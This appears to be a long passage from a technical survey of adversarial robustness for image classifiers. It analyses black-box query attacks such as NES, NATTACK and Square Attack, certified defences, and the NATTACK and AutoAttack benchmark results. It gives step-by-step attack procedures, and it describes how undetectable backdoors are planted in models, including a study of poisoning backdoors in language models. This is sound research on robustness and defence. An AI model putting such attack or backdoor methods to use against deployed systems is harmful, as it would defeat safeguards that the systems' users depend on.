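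An average is also the wrong measure when the defender chooses after the attack is fixed, because the defender can pick functions on which the attack does badly, even if such functions are rare.

### The price of having no gradient

Suppose now that the scores do slope towards an adversarial image, but that the attacker must work out the slope from queries. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, calculate what this costs for convex problems, which have a single valley and no false bottoms. Let $R$ measure the size of the search region, $G$ the steepness of the function and $d$ the number of dimensions. After $k$ steps, the distance from the best possible value is at most of order

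$$\frac{RG}{\sqrt{k}}\ \text{ with gradients},\qquad \frac{RG\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{k}}\ \text{ with two function values per step}.$$

The first method needs about $(RG/\epsilon)^2$ steps to get within $\epsilon$ of the best value, and the second needs about $d$ times as many. Duchi and colleagues also prove that no method using only function values can do better by more than a constant factor or, in some cases, a logarithmic factor.

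For a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 3,072. If the ratio carried over directly, 20 steps of a gradient attack would become about 61,000 steps with two queries each. That number is large, but far smaller than $10^{30}$. An attack without the gradient would therefore need many more steps but could still be feasible, as long as it had some information about direction.

The ratio does not carry over directly, and it can be too high or too low. The loss that an attacker maximises is not convex, so neither method is guaranteed to find the best change. Randomised defences may also need more queries than the formula suggests. The two function values in each pair must share the same random draw so that subtracting one from the other cancels the noise, and a defence that draws fresh randomness for every query breaks this condition.

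Attacking an undefended network, however, often takes far fewer queries. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), successful query attacks on image models usually take hundreds to thousands of queries. Suya and colleagues explain that the best attacks save queries by searching for changes in a much smaller space than the full set of pixels and then mapping them back to the image. The number of extra queries needed without a gradient then depends more on how many directions matter to the model than on how many pixels the image has.

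### Matching the best white-box attack

NATTACK claims that black-box queries did about as well as white-box attacks. Głuch and Urbanke ask how many queries it takes in theory to do this. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the distribution of the data and the learning algorithm, but not which examples the model trained on or any random choices made in training. Each query returns only a label.

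Their measure, query complexity, is the smallest $q$ for which some attacker can reach at least half the error rate of the best white-box attack, with probability at least 0.99 over the choice of training set. In a more general form the permitted probability of failure is $\kappa$. Their main theorem is

$$q\;\ge\;\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{\sup_{\pi}\Pr[\pi\text{ works}]}.$$

Here $\pi$ is an attack plan that assigns a permitted change to every input. It "works" against a trained classifier if it causes at least half as much error as the best white-box attack. The probability is over the classifiers that training might have produced.

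With $q$ yes-or-no answers, the attacker can distinguish at most $2^q$ cases and so choose among at most $2^q$ plans. If each plan works against at most a share $s$ of the possible classifiers, all the plans together cover at most a share $2^q s$, which must be at least $1-\kappa$. For example, if the best plan works against one classifier in a million and $\kappa$ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

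Twenty is a small number, and the bound becomes large only when training can produce an enormous variety of decision boundaries, the surfaces where the model's answer changes. Głuch and Urbanke demonstrate this on a task with two parallel lines of points, one for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example, so an attacker who locates its boundary in one place learns little about the boundary elsewhere. To reach a set fraction of the white-box error, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. If the model's boundary is instead a single straight line, the attacker can find two points on it with two binary searches and work out the rest, using a number of queries that does not grow with the training set.

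For a small type of neural network on another artificial task, they prove a bound proportional to the dimension $d$, but only after simplifying the network's errors. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack and suggest that about $d^2$ queries should be enough.

These results show that equal performance is not guaranteed, even for an attacker with unlimited computing power. They don't set a lower bound for the CIFAR-10 experiments, because the tasks are artificial and the definition requires the attacker to finish querying before attacking any image. NATTACK instead queries the model separately for each image and needs to find only one change that works on that image, without mapping the rest of the boundary.

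### Adversarial inputs that nobody can find

In the hidden-region example, an attacker who has the weights might find the region by reading the code. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, construct classifiers for which even this would fail. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few of the application's least significant digits, without the bank noticing.

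The company can do this with a digital signature, a cryptographic tool in which the owner of a secret key signs messages and anyone with the matching public key can check them. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The holder of the secret key can alter any input to trigger the change, but anyone else would have to forge a signature to do so.

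Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, even when given a full description of the altered model. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. If the original classifier had no adversarial examples, every input to the altered one has an adversarial example, but no efficient attacker without the key can find any of them. The altered classifier's true robust accuracy is then zero, but it would appear as robust as the original under every feasible attack that doesn't use the key.

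The condition about the original classifier matters because the signature check does not remove ordinary adversarial examples. If the classifier had any, an attacker could find them as before.

This construction does not hide the signature check itself, so an expert who reads the model could see that something is wrong and remove the check. A second construction hides the tampering even from someone who reads the model. The company runs an approved training algorithm on approved data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard assumptions about the difficulty of lattice problems, no efficient test can then tell the model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights. This second construction applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer of random features. Unlike with the signature version, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same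 secret pattern to any input, so one observed example is enough to reveal the pattern.

The signature classifiers are a stronger counterexample to the universal claim than the hidden region. The hidden region stops black-box attackers because they lack information, but an attacker with a signature classifier's full weights still lacks the computing power to forge a signature. Therefore, no efficient attack, black-box or white-box, can defeat every classifier in a class that includes a signature classifier for each possible key.

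### Certified defences

Other defences ensure that there is nothing to find. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular image can alter the model's answer. One way to obtain it is to limit how quickly the scores can change. Let $m(x)$ be the gap between the score for the correct class and the next highest score. If the gap can shrink by at most $L$ for each unit of distance, the answer cannot change within

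$$r=\frac{m(x)}{L}$$

of the image. With a gap of 0.5 and $L=1$, every change smaller than 0.5 fails. Exhaustive search would fail too.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and can certify at a given radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, which may be much higher because many certification methods use approximations. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) describes one that computes the worst case over a set somewhat larger than the outputs the network can really produce. If that worst case is harmless, the image is safe, but if it is harmful, the image may still be safe because the network may be unable to produce that output.

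The guarantees are still costly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10:

| Method and L-infinity bound | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| AD-CERT, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| AD-CERT, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% |

No attack within 8/255 can bring SortNet below 40.39% accuracy. If the attacker tries only images that SortNet initially classifies correctly, the attack can succeed on at most 26.3% of them. But some of this safety comes at the expense of accuracy on unaltered images, which is more than 30 percentage points lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has no such guarantee.

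Guarantees also shrink as the radius grows. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 85.4% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but certified accuracy of 44.3% at an L2 radius of 0.75 and at most 12.5% at 2. Larger models do not automatically fix this. *LipNeXt* (2026) takes methods that limit how quickly a network's scores change and extends them to networks with billions of parameters. As its networks grew and trained on extra generated images, ordinary accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell.

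Certification can also protect a classifier whose builder planted a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging any classifier's answers over random points around each input removes all adversarial examples within a chosen distance. More averaging protects against larger changes but makes the answers less accurate. The guarantee does not cover changes larger than the chosen distance.

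*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) proves that learning tasks of limited complexity (bounded VC dimension) allow defences that hold against attackers with unlimited computing power. No attack can therefore beat every possible defence on such tasks.

### Trained networks are not worst cases

In practice, nobody deploys a classifier with a randomly scattered hidden region. Networks learn by gradient descent from examples, which tends to produce scores that change gradually as the image changes. An image that nearly fools the model usually gets a lower score for the correct class than one that doesn't come close, and an attacker can use that difference to guide the search.

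Webb and colleagues directly compared guided and blind search on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 safety properties that other researchers had specified for it. Formal verification had shown that 172 of these properties could be violated. Blind sampling with $10^{10}$ inputs per property found no violation for 8 of the 172. A search guided by the network's scores found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each, compared with 3 minutes for blind sampling.

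The guided search starts with 10,000 random inputs and keeps the tenth that score closest to a violation. It copies these to get back to 10,000, moves each copy around at random without letting its score fall below the lowest one kept, and repeats. Each round makes violations ten times less rare among the inputs being searched. With the settings in that experiment, a round takes about 10 million evaluations, so blind guessing is faster for a region that contains one input in a million. For a region of one in $10^{30}$, about 30 rounds and 300 million evaluations could replace $10^{30}$ blind guesses, if the scores lead the search there. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss violations in extremely small regions.

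Scores can also remain useful when gradients are not. *Square Attack* (2019), which uses random search and only the model's scores, reports that it can improve on white-box estimates of robustness for models with masked, or obfuscated, gradients. This supports the reply, at least where the model returns scores.

It is less clear whether training could ever hide adversarial inputs as well as cryptography does. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if an attacker plants a backdoor only by choosing the labels of some training examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. The training procedure had to learn that rule from the attacker's examples, so the defender can run the same procedure. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each backdoor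 was learnable by both attacker and defender or by neither. Hiding a rule cryptographically requires another method, such as writing it directly into the weights. This result makes it less plausible that ordinary training would produce a signature check by accident. But Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of triggers, and a black-box attacker has none until the first success.

Defenders can also reduce the signal on purpose, which makes the reply weaker for defended models than for ordinary ones. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) analyses a defence that combines the model's function with a second one whose gradients conflict with the model's. An attacker who estimates the slope from queries then needs more steps to guarantee the same progress, and may lose the guarantee entirely. The analysis limits only what the attacker can be sure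 of achieving, so it does not prove that the attack fails.

One fixed algorithm may still defeat every defence in a class, within a stated budget, if two conditions hold. The defended models must have adversarial inputs outside any certified region, and their replies to failed attempts must indicate which changes bring the attacker closer to success. If the second condition meant only that the attack works, the claim would be true by definition, so testers need to check it separately. They can make small permitted changes to an input and measure whether the scores change, and whether using those score changes to guide further changes raises the attacker's objective more than random changes do. If the replies pass that test and the attack still fails, the claim is false for that defence.

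## One algorithm against 13 defences: the NATTACK experiment

NATTACK modifies a search method that other researchers had already used on image classifiers. Li and colleagues ran it on 13 defended networks, and 11 of them misclassified more than 90% of the images it attempted. Researchers had already attacked eight of the 13 networks in earlier studies, using methods chosen for each defence. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether one attack could replace several attacks chosen for particular defences.

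### Earlier attacks without gradients

In 2018 Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates a slope from pairs of queries in random directions, to break defences with useless gradients. But they chose the attack to suit the defence. They used SPSA against JPEG compression, PixelDefend and adversarial training, and ordinary PGD against a defence that cleans images with a second network. Against one that resizes images at random, they followed the gradient but drew a new random resizing for each step. They allowed SPSA up to 100 rounds, each with a batch of 8,192, because they wanted reliable attacks more than efficient ones. Even so, the adversarially trained network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

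Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a close relative called natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker makes $n$ noisy copies of an image $x$ by adding random noise $\sigma\delta_i$, submits them, and records the probability $F$ that the model gives to the class the attacker wants. The average of the noise, weighted by those probabilities, is an estimate of the gradient:

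$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[F]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,F(x+\sigma\delta_i).$$

Copies that score well pull the estimate towards the noise that was added to them. Ilyas and colleagues then ran PGD with this estimate in place of the true gradient. On an undefended ImageNet network, the attack produced the chosen wrong label for 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries and the same settings for every image. They did not test the attack on defended networks.

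The choice of gradient-free method mattered a good deal on defended networks, although Uesato and colleagues had thought it relatively unimportant. When they compared SPSA and NES on an undefended ImageNet network, the two performed almost identically, both cutting its accuracy to 2% with a batch of 2,048. When Li and colleagues ran the NES attack on defended networks, it succeeded 96.5% of the time against thermometer encoding but only 8.5% against pixel deflection, a defence that swaps random pixels with their neighbours. They suggest that PGD needs a fairly accurate gradient, and that NES cannot supply one when the network's scores change abruptly.

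### Searching for a distribution

Instead of searching for one adversarial image, NATTACK searches for a probability distribution over permitted images from which a random draw is likely to fool the network. It needs a loss for each image, and Li and colleagues use

$$f(x')=\max\Big(0,\;\log F(x')_y-\max_{c\ne y}\log F(x')_c\Big),$$

where $F(x')_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and $y$ is the correct class. If the network gives the correct class 0.8 and the next class 0.1, the loss is $\log 8$, or about 2.08. At 0.5 and 0.4 it is 0.22, and once another class overtakes the correct one it is zero.

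Let $S$ be the set of permitted images and $\pi_S(x'\mid\theta)$ a distribution over it with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The attack minimises the average loss of an image drawn from that distribution:

$$J(\theta)=\int f(x')\,\pi_S(x'\mid\theta)\,dx'.$$

Averaging helps because the average loss $J$ can be smooth even when the loss $f$ is not. For example, a defence that rounds off colour values can make $f$ change in sudden steps. Moving a whole cloud of images slightly pushes some of them across a step, so their average loss changes a little.

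The attacker can find out which way to move the cloud without differentiating the network. *AdvFlow* (2020), a later black-box attack, describes this as the log-likelihood trick. If $z=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$ is a random draw around a mean $\mu$, with $\epsilon$ standard normal noise, and $x'$ is the image made from $z$, then

$$\nabla_\mu J=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x')\,\nabla_\mu\log\mathcal{N}(z\mid\mu,\sigma^2)\big]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x')\,\epsilon\big].$$

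The only derivative in the formula is that of the normal distribution, which the attacker chose, so the formula still holds when the steps between $z$ and the loss include rounding, compression or clipping.

Each round of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw $b$ noise vectors $\epsilon_i$ and set $z_i=\mu+\sigma\epsilon_i$.
2. Turn each $z_i$ into an image with the change of variable $g(z)=\tfrac12(\tanh z+1)$. The function $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so every colour value ends up between 0 and 1.
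3. Project the image into the permitted region, as PGD does.
4. Submit the projected images and compute their losses $f_i$.
5. Standardise the losses by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives $\hat f_i$.
6. Update the mean: $\mu\leftarrow\mu-\dfrac{\eta}{b\sigma}\sum_i\hat f_i\,\epsilon_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The attack then draws images from the distribution until one fools the network. It learns only the distribution's mean, and Li and colleagues chose the spread $\sigma$ by trying several values. For ImageNet, they kept $z$ the size of a CIFAR-10 image and enlarged it by interpolation, so the search has 3,072 dimensions instead of 268,203, the number of colour values in a 299 × 299 image.

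NATTACK differs from the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues less than its different goal suggests. Both differentiate a loss averaged over normal noise. But the NES attack queries unprojected images, takes a fixed-size step in the direction of the gradient estimate's sign, and then projects the result. NATTACK includes the projection in the loss, so it queries only images that the attacker is allowed to use. It also standardises the losses, which keeps the updates at a similar scale when the losses shrink. This let Li and colleagues use one constant learning rate.

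### One update by hand

As an example, suppose a single colour value has a current mean of 0, which the change of variable turns into 0.5, a mid-grey. The example uses Li and colleagues' settings, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\eta=0.008$, but only four samples. The samples' losses average 1.0 and have a standard deviation of 0.158.

| Noise $\epsilon_i$ | Loss $f_i$ | Standardised loss $\hat f_i$ | $\hat f_i\,\epsilon_i$ |
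|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.8 | −1.265 | −1.265 |
| −1 | 1.2 | 1.265 | −1.265 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.632 | −0.316 |
| −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.632 | −0.316 |

The last column adds up to −3.162. The multiplier $\eta/(b\sigma)$ is $0.008/(4\times0.1)=0.02$, so the new mean is

$$0-0.02\times(-3.162)\approx0.063.$$

The brighter samples had lower losses, so the mean moved towards brighter values. In the image, the colour value at the centre of the distribution rose from 0.5 to about 0.532, an increase of about 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If the original value was also 0.5, this is roughly the largest change that a bound of 8/255 allows.

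A real update moves each value much less, because the loss depends on thousands of them. Suppose the loss depended linearly and equally on all 3,072 values. Its correlation with the noise in any one value would then be $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018, and the useful part of each update would be about 0.0014. With 300 samples, the random error in each update would be about 0.0046, three times as large. Over many rounds, however, the useful part adds up in proportion to the number of rounds, while the error grows only with the square root of that number, so the useful part would be larger after about ten rounds. A real network is not that simple, but the calculation shows how 300 samples can guide a search over 3,072 values.

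NATTACK also uses wide noise: around mid-grey, a $\sigma$ of 0.1 typically shifts colour values by about 13 steps, while the bound allows 8. Projection therefore moves more than half of the sampled values to the limits of the permitted range, and each round samples the whole range. Ilyas and colleagues used noise of 0.001, a quarter of one step, in their own experiments. Wider samples are more likely to cross the jumps in output created by rounding off or re-encoding the image, which may explain part of NATTACK's advantage on defences that use these methods.

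### The 13 defences

Li and colleagues took 13 defences published in 2018 or 2019 and tested each with the data and the limit on image changes from its own paper. Nine of the defences were for CIFAR-10 classifiers and four were for ImageNet classifiers. They attacked every CIFAR-10 test image that the network classified correctly, except with adversarial training, where they used only 1,000 images because of the computation required. For ImageNet they used 1,000 random images. Any wrong label counted as a success.

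The table also gives the success rates that Li and colleagues report for white-box attacks, mostly BPDA and its variants. The last column shows NATTACK's success rate as robust accuracy. Bounds are L-infinity unless marked otherwise.

| Defence | Bound | White-box success | NATTACK success | Robust accuracy left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Adversarial training | 0.031 | 46.9% | 47.9% | 45.5% |
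| ADV-BNN (adversarial training with random weights) | 0.035 | 48.3% | 75.3% | 19.7% |
| THERM-ADV (thermometer encoding with adversarial training) | 0.031 | 76.1% | 91.2% | 7.8% |
| CAS-ADV (adversarial training in two stages) | 0.015 | 85.0% | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| ADV-GAN (training against a network that generates attacks) | 0.031 | 48.9% | 98.3% | 1.5% |
| LID (a measure of distance to neighbouring images) | 0.031 | 95.0% | 100% | 0% |
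| Thermometer encoding | 0.031 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SAP (switches off neurons at random) | 0.031 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| RSE (adds noise inside the network and combines predictions) | 0.031 | – | 100% | 0% |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| Guided denoiser (cleans images with a second network) | 0.031 | 100% | 95.5% | 3.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 0.031 | 100% | 96.5% | 2.7% |
| Input transformations (such as cropping and compression) | 0.05 (L2) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
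| Pixel deflection | 0.015 | 97.0% | 100% | 0% |

NATTACK did better than the white-box attack on seven defences, equally well on three and slightly worse on two. The significance of this result depends on how well the white-box attacks were run. The comparison with other black-box attacks is better evidence of whether one algorithm can defeat many defences. ZOO, an older attack that estimates the slope one colour value at a time, had a success rate of 96.1% on CAS-ADV and 0% on thermometer encoding. The NES attack's success rate also varied widely. Apart from the two defences at the top of the table, NATTACK's results were far more consistent.

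Adversarial training is the clear exception. Its designers had measured 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and NATTACK left it with 45.5%, which is no real difference on 1,000 images. NATTACK's lead of one percentage point over the white-box attack is only about ten images. Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial training remains one of the best defences. A bigger budget may not help much. *RobustBlack* (2024) gave two other black-box attacks four times their usual budget against an adversarially trained network, and both still did worse than they had with the usual budget against the undefended version.

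ADV-BNN had seemed to improve on adversarial training by making the network's weights random, but NATTACK left it with less than half the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training, though ADV-BNN was tested at a slightly looser bound. Zimmermann's *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019) reached a similar conclusion using gradients. ADV-BNN's designers had tested it with an attack that computed the gradient at each step from a single random draw of the weights. When Zimmermann averaged the gradient over many draws, accuracy on another image dataset, STL-10, fell from 37.6% to 30.3%, about the same as the 30.6% for a network with ordinary adversarial training. NATTACK averages over many queries in every round, so its user doesn't need to know that the network is random.

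The 13 defences are not fully independent of one another. Thermometer encoding appears twice, with and without adversarial training, and five entries rely at least partly on some form of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues report that LID's designers proposed it as a way to describe and detect adversarial images, not as a defence.

The bounds are also uncertain for some entries. Li and colleagues' code page gives different bounds for four of the 13 defences, while the other nine agree. The page swaps the bounds for CAS-ADV and ADV-GAN, lists 0.031 instead of 0.015 for pixel deflection, and gives an L2 bound of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for input transformations. Athalye and colleagues use both L2 figures in the paper that the input transformations model came from. This tenfold difference could completely change the result for that defence.

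### Which changes made the difference

To find out why NATTACK did better than the NES attack, Li and colleagues added NATTACK's features to the NES attack one at a time and measured the success rate on two defended networks.

| Version of the attack | THERM-ADV | SAP |
|---|---:|---:|
| NES attack | 42.3% | 96.2% |
| With projection inside the loss | 54.7% | 97.7% |
| With the change of variable as well | 83.3% | 98.9% |
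| With standardised losses as well | 90.9% | 100% |
| NATTACK | 91.2% | 100% |

On THERM-ADV, the change of variable added the most, 28.6 percentage points. But Li and colleagues added the features in only one order, and the gain from each may depend on which others are already there. The SAP results provide little evidence either way, because the NES attack had already nearly beaten that defence.

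The results rule out the explanation that THERM-ADV resists query attacks because its replies carry too little information. The NES attack and NATTACK both work from the network's scores, but NES fooled it on less than half of the images and NATTACK on nine in ten. A low success rate for one black-box attack is therefore weak evidence that black-box attacks in general will fail. The same caution applies to NATTACK's own 47.9% success rate against adversarial training, although the white-box result there agrees with it.

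### Images that fool one network only

In the transfer test, Li and colleagues took 1,000 images that NATTACK had altered to fool each network and tried them on the other networks. Most images made for one defended network failed to fool the others. Images made for defended networks fooled undefended ones more often than the reverse.

How well attack images transferred between defences depended on the underlying network as well as the defence. SAP, thermometer encoding and THERM-ADV all use the same type of network. Images made to attack the undefended version of that network transferred better to SAP and thermometer encoding than to other defences, but rarely fooled THERM-ADV. Images made to attack adversarial training and ADV-BNN transferred fairly well to other defences, but those two resisted images made for the others.

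BPDA's images transferred better between networks than NATTACK's. Li and colleagues suspect that gradients lead an attack to weaknesses that networks share, whereas NATTACK uses only the scores of the network it is attacking. An attacker using NATTACK cannot save many queries by reusing images made for one defended network on the next.

### Queries, scores and second attempts

The default settings allow 600 rounds of 300 samples, or 180,000 queries per image. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues quoted a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for a commercial image service. At that price, 180,000 queries would cost about $430. Li and colleagues say that, with a good starting point, the attack often succeeds in under 100 rounds, or fewer than 30,000 queries.

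A smaller sample saves queries but lowers the success rate. With 40 samples per round on ImageNet, NATTACK succeeded on 82% of images. This rose to 91.9% when a separate network predicted a starting point for each image. That network learned from adversarial images that NATTACK had produced on the training data, so an attacker would also have to count the queries used to make them.

The ranking of defences also depends on when the attack stops. The attack eventually succeeded on every image against SAP, but more slowly than against an undefended network, RSE, LID or plain thermometer encoding. If the attacker had been tightly limited in queries, SAP would have looked like a useful defence.

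NATTACK needs the network's scores. The attacker in these experiments saw the probability of every class, although the loss uses only two of them. While the network still gives the right answer, these are the two highest, so a service that returned just its top few scores would be enough. If it returned only a label, the attack would have no differences in loss to learn from. The NES attack can be adapted to work with labels alone, but Ilyas and colleagues found that the median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 2.7 million.

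Li and colleagues say that the default settings defeated most of the defences and about 90% of inputs in the other cases, and that they then re-tuned the learning rate and sample size for the remaining images. This description cannot be quite right, because the success rates against adversarial training and ADV-BNN were well below 90% even after re-tuning. The published rates combine both stages, so they don't show how much the re-tuning added. If the default settings reached about 90% on the five defences that ended between 91.2% and 98.3%, re-tuning would have added about one to eight percentage points, too little to change the overall result. Any increase in the sample size also raises the limit above 180,000 queries, unless the attacker cuts the number of rounds to match.

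A success rate of exactly 100% against a randomised defence may also be a little too high, because a random network can mislabel an image by chance. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the network mislabels the image, and they do not describe checking whether the same image fools a random network repeatedly. If such a network mislabels an unaltered image once in every 1,000 tries, it will almost certainly make at least one mistake over 180,000 queries, even if the attack achieves nothing. Athalye and colleagues guarded against this by also requiring ten wrong answers out of ten. Under that rule, SAP's accuracy under their attack was still below 10%, compared with zero under the ordinary count, so its defeat was not just luck.

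### A rerun with fixed settings

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, independently tested NATTACK along with 14 other attacks. They kept its settings the same for every defence and limited it to 20,000 queries per image, a ninth of the original allowance. BIM is a white-box attack very similar to PGD, and they adapted it where a defence hid or randomised the gradient. These are some of the accuracies they measured on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

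| Defence | Unaltered images | NES | NATTACK | BIM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
| TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 84.9% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 56.8% |
| Convex (training for certified robustness) | 66.3% | 44.0% | 33.1% | 34.3% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| ADP (a group of networks trained to differ) | 94.1% | 12.1% | 2.4% | 12.2% |
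| RSE | 86.1% | 79.7% | 48.6% | 23.5% |

This is a cleaner test of the claim that NATTACK needs no tuning, and on most defences it supports the original paper. NATTACK was the best score-based attack on every defence in the table, and it came close to BIM or beat it on all but RSE. It reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 48.6%, only about three percentage points higher than in the original experiment, which used a much larger budget.

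Li and colleagues report a 100% success rate against RSE, but in the rerun, which used a smaller budget and different settings, the network kept 48.6% accuracy, a success rate of about 44%. Dong and colleagues think that random predictions make the estimated search directions unreliable. Carlini and colleagues had likewise named randomised models as the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail. The smaller budget could explain the gap, and so could the choice of network, since the two versions of RSE had different accuracies on unaltered images. Counting a single lucky mistake as a success could also have raised the original figure.

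### How universal, and how complete

Most of NATTACK's successes belong in the third row of the earlier table of what stays fixed between defences, because the algorithm and its settings stay the same and only the inputs and the learned distribution change. The images for which it was re-tuned belong in the row below. All of Dong and colleagues' results belong in the third row, but they include far fewer total defeats.

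In the original experiment, the attack fooled six defences every time, as it did the undefended networks that Li and colleagues also tested. Five more came close to total failure, with between 1.5% and 7.8% accuracy. One of these, THERM-ADV, adds an encoding to adversarial training but did much worse than adversarial training alone. ADV-BNN lost most of its accuracy but kept 19.7%. The attack did not meaningfully defeat adversarial training, whose accuracy was close to what its designers had reported. Li and colleagues conclude that their algorithm "defeats 13 defended DNNs", but a fairer count is 11 defences broken or nearly broken, one badly weakened and one not defeated.

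All 13 defences also predate NATTACK. The experiment is good evidence that one score-based search can replace a collection of tailored attacks on defences of that generation, if the attacker can make up to 180,000 queries per image and sometimes a second attempt with other settings. It is weaker evidence about later defences.

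## Fixed attacks run on dozens of image defences

Li and colleagues adjusted two of NATTACK's settings for the images that resisted it. A stricter test is to run an attack on many more defences without changing any settings. In 2020, Croce and Hein did this with AutoAttack, their set of four attacks, on 49 models from published papers. One of the four, Square Attack, is a black-box attack, and they list its results separately, so their tables also show how well a single black-box attack works without tuning.

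### Square Attack

Square Attack is a random search. It changes part of the image at random, submits the result, and keeps the change only if it brings the model closer to a mistake. The version for L-infinity bounds that *Square Attack* describes uses nearly the same loss as NATTACK, the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. At a bound of 8/255, with colour values from 0 to 255, the attack works as follows:

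1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, move each of the three colours up by 8 or down by 8, at random.
2. Pick a random position for a square patch. Inside the patch, set each colour either to 8 above its original values or to 8 below them, again at random.
3. Clip any value that falls outside 0 to 255, submit the image, and work out the lead.
4. If the lead is the smallest so far, keep the patch. Otherwise undo it.
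5. Go back to step 2, using smaller patches as the search goes on, until the model mislabels the image or the queries run out.

Except where clipping changes it, every colour value is at one end of its permitted range. Each proposal uses one query, so the attack can improve the image after every query, while NATTACK submits 300 images before each update.

The only free setting is $p$, the share of the image that the first patch covers. The attack halves this share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries, and twice more if the budget is 10,000. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, $p=0.8$ gives a patch 29 pixels wide at first, then 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 and 4. The attack therefore moves from repainting most of the image to adjusting details.

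The patches are square because the first layer of an image network usually slides small filters across the image, and a filter's output can change most when every pixel under it has changed. Of all shapes with the same area, a square has room for the most filter positions. A 6 × 6 patch holds 16 positions of a 3 × 3 filter, while a 3 × 12 patch, also 36 pixels, holds only 10. On an undefended ImageNet network, Square Attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 339 for a version that changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions. Starting from stripes instead of random noise lowered the median number of queries per success from 26 to 11.

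Square Attack does well where gradients are misleading. Logit squeezing, for example, is a defence that trains a model to keep its raw scores small. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with this defence kept 70.6% accuracy after one run of PGD, a gradient-based attack, and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts. A single run of Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 2.6%.

However, the attack's configuration varied across these experiments. The starting share $p$ was 0.05 for undefended ImageNet networks, 0.3 for logit squeezing and a related defence, and 0.8 for adversarially trained MNIST networks. Croce and Hein removed this choice by using 0.8 everywhere.

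### What AutoAttack contains

AutoAttack's other three attacks use gradients. Two are versions of PGD with the automatic step size described earlier, and each maximises a different loss.

One attack uses cross-entropy, the usual loss, which stops working when a model gives the right class a probability of nearly 1. Each term in the loss's gradient is multiplied either by the probability of a wrong class or by one minus the probability of the right class. All these factors are then nearly zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying all the model's raw scores by a constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. For example, if the three highest raw scores are 10, 8 and 5 and the rest are negligible, the top class has a probability of about 88%. After multiplication by 1,000, that probability rounds to 100% and the gradient becomes zero.

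The other version of PGD uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_i$ is the raw score of class $i$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it is $-2/5$, both before and after the multiplication. One of the CIFAR-10 models had gradients that were almost entirely zero. The cross-entropy attack left it at 79.67% accuracy and the ratio attack at 41.16%. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

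The third gradient attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's prediction. The last attack in the set, Square Attack, runs once, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

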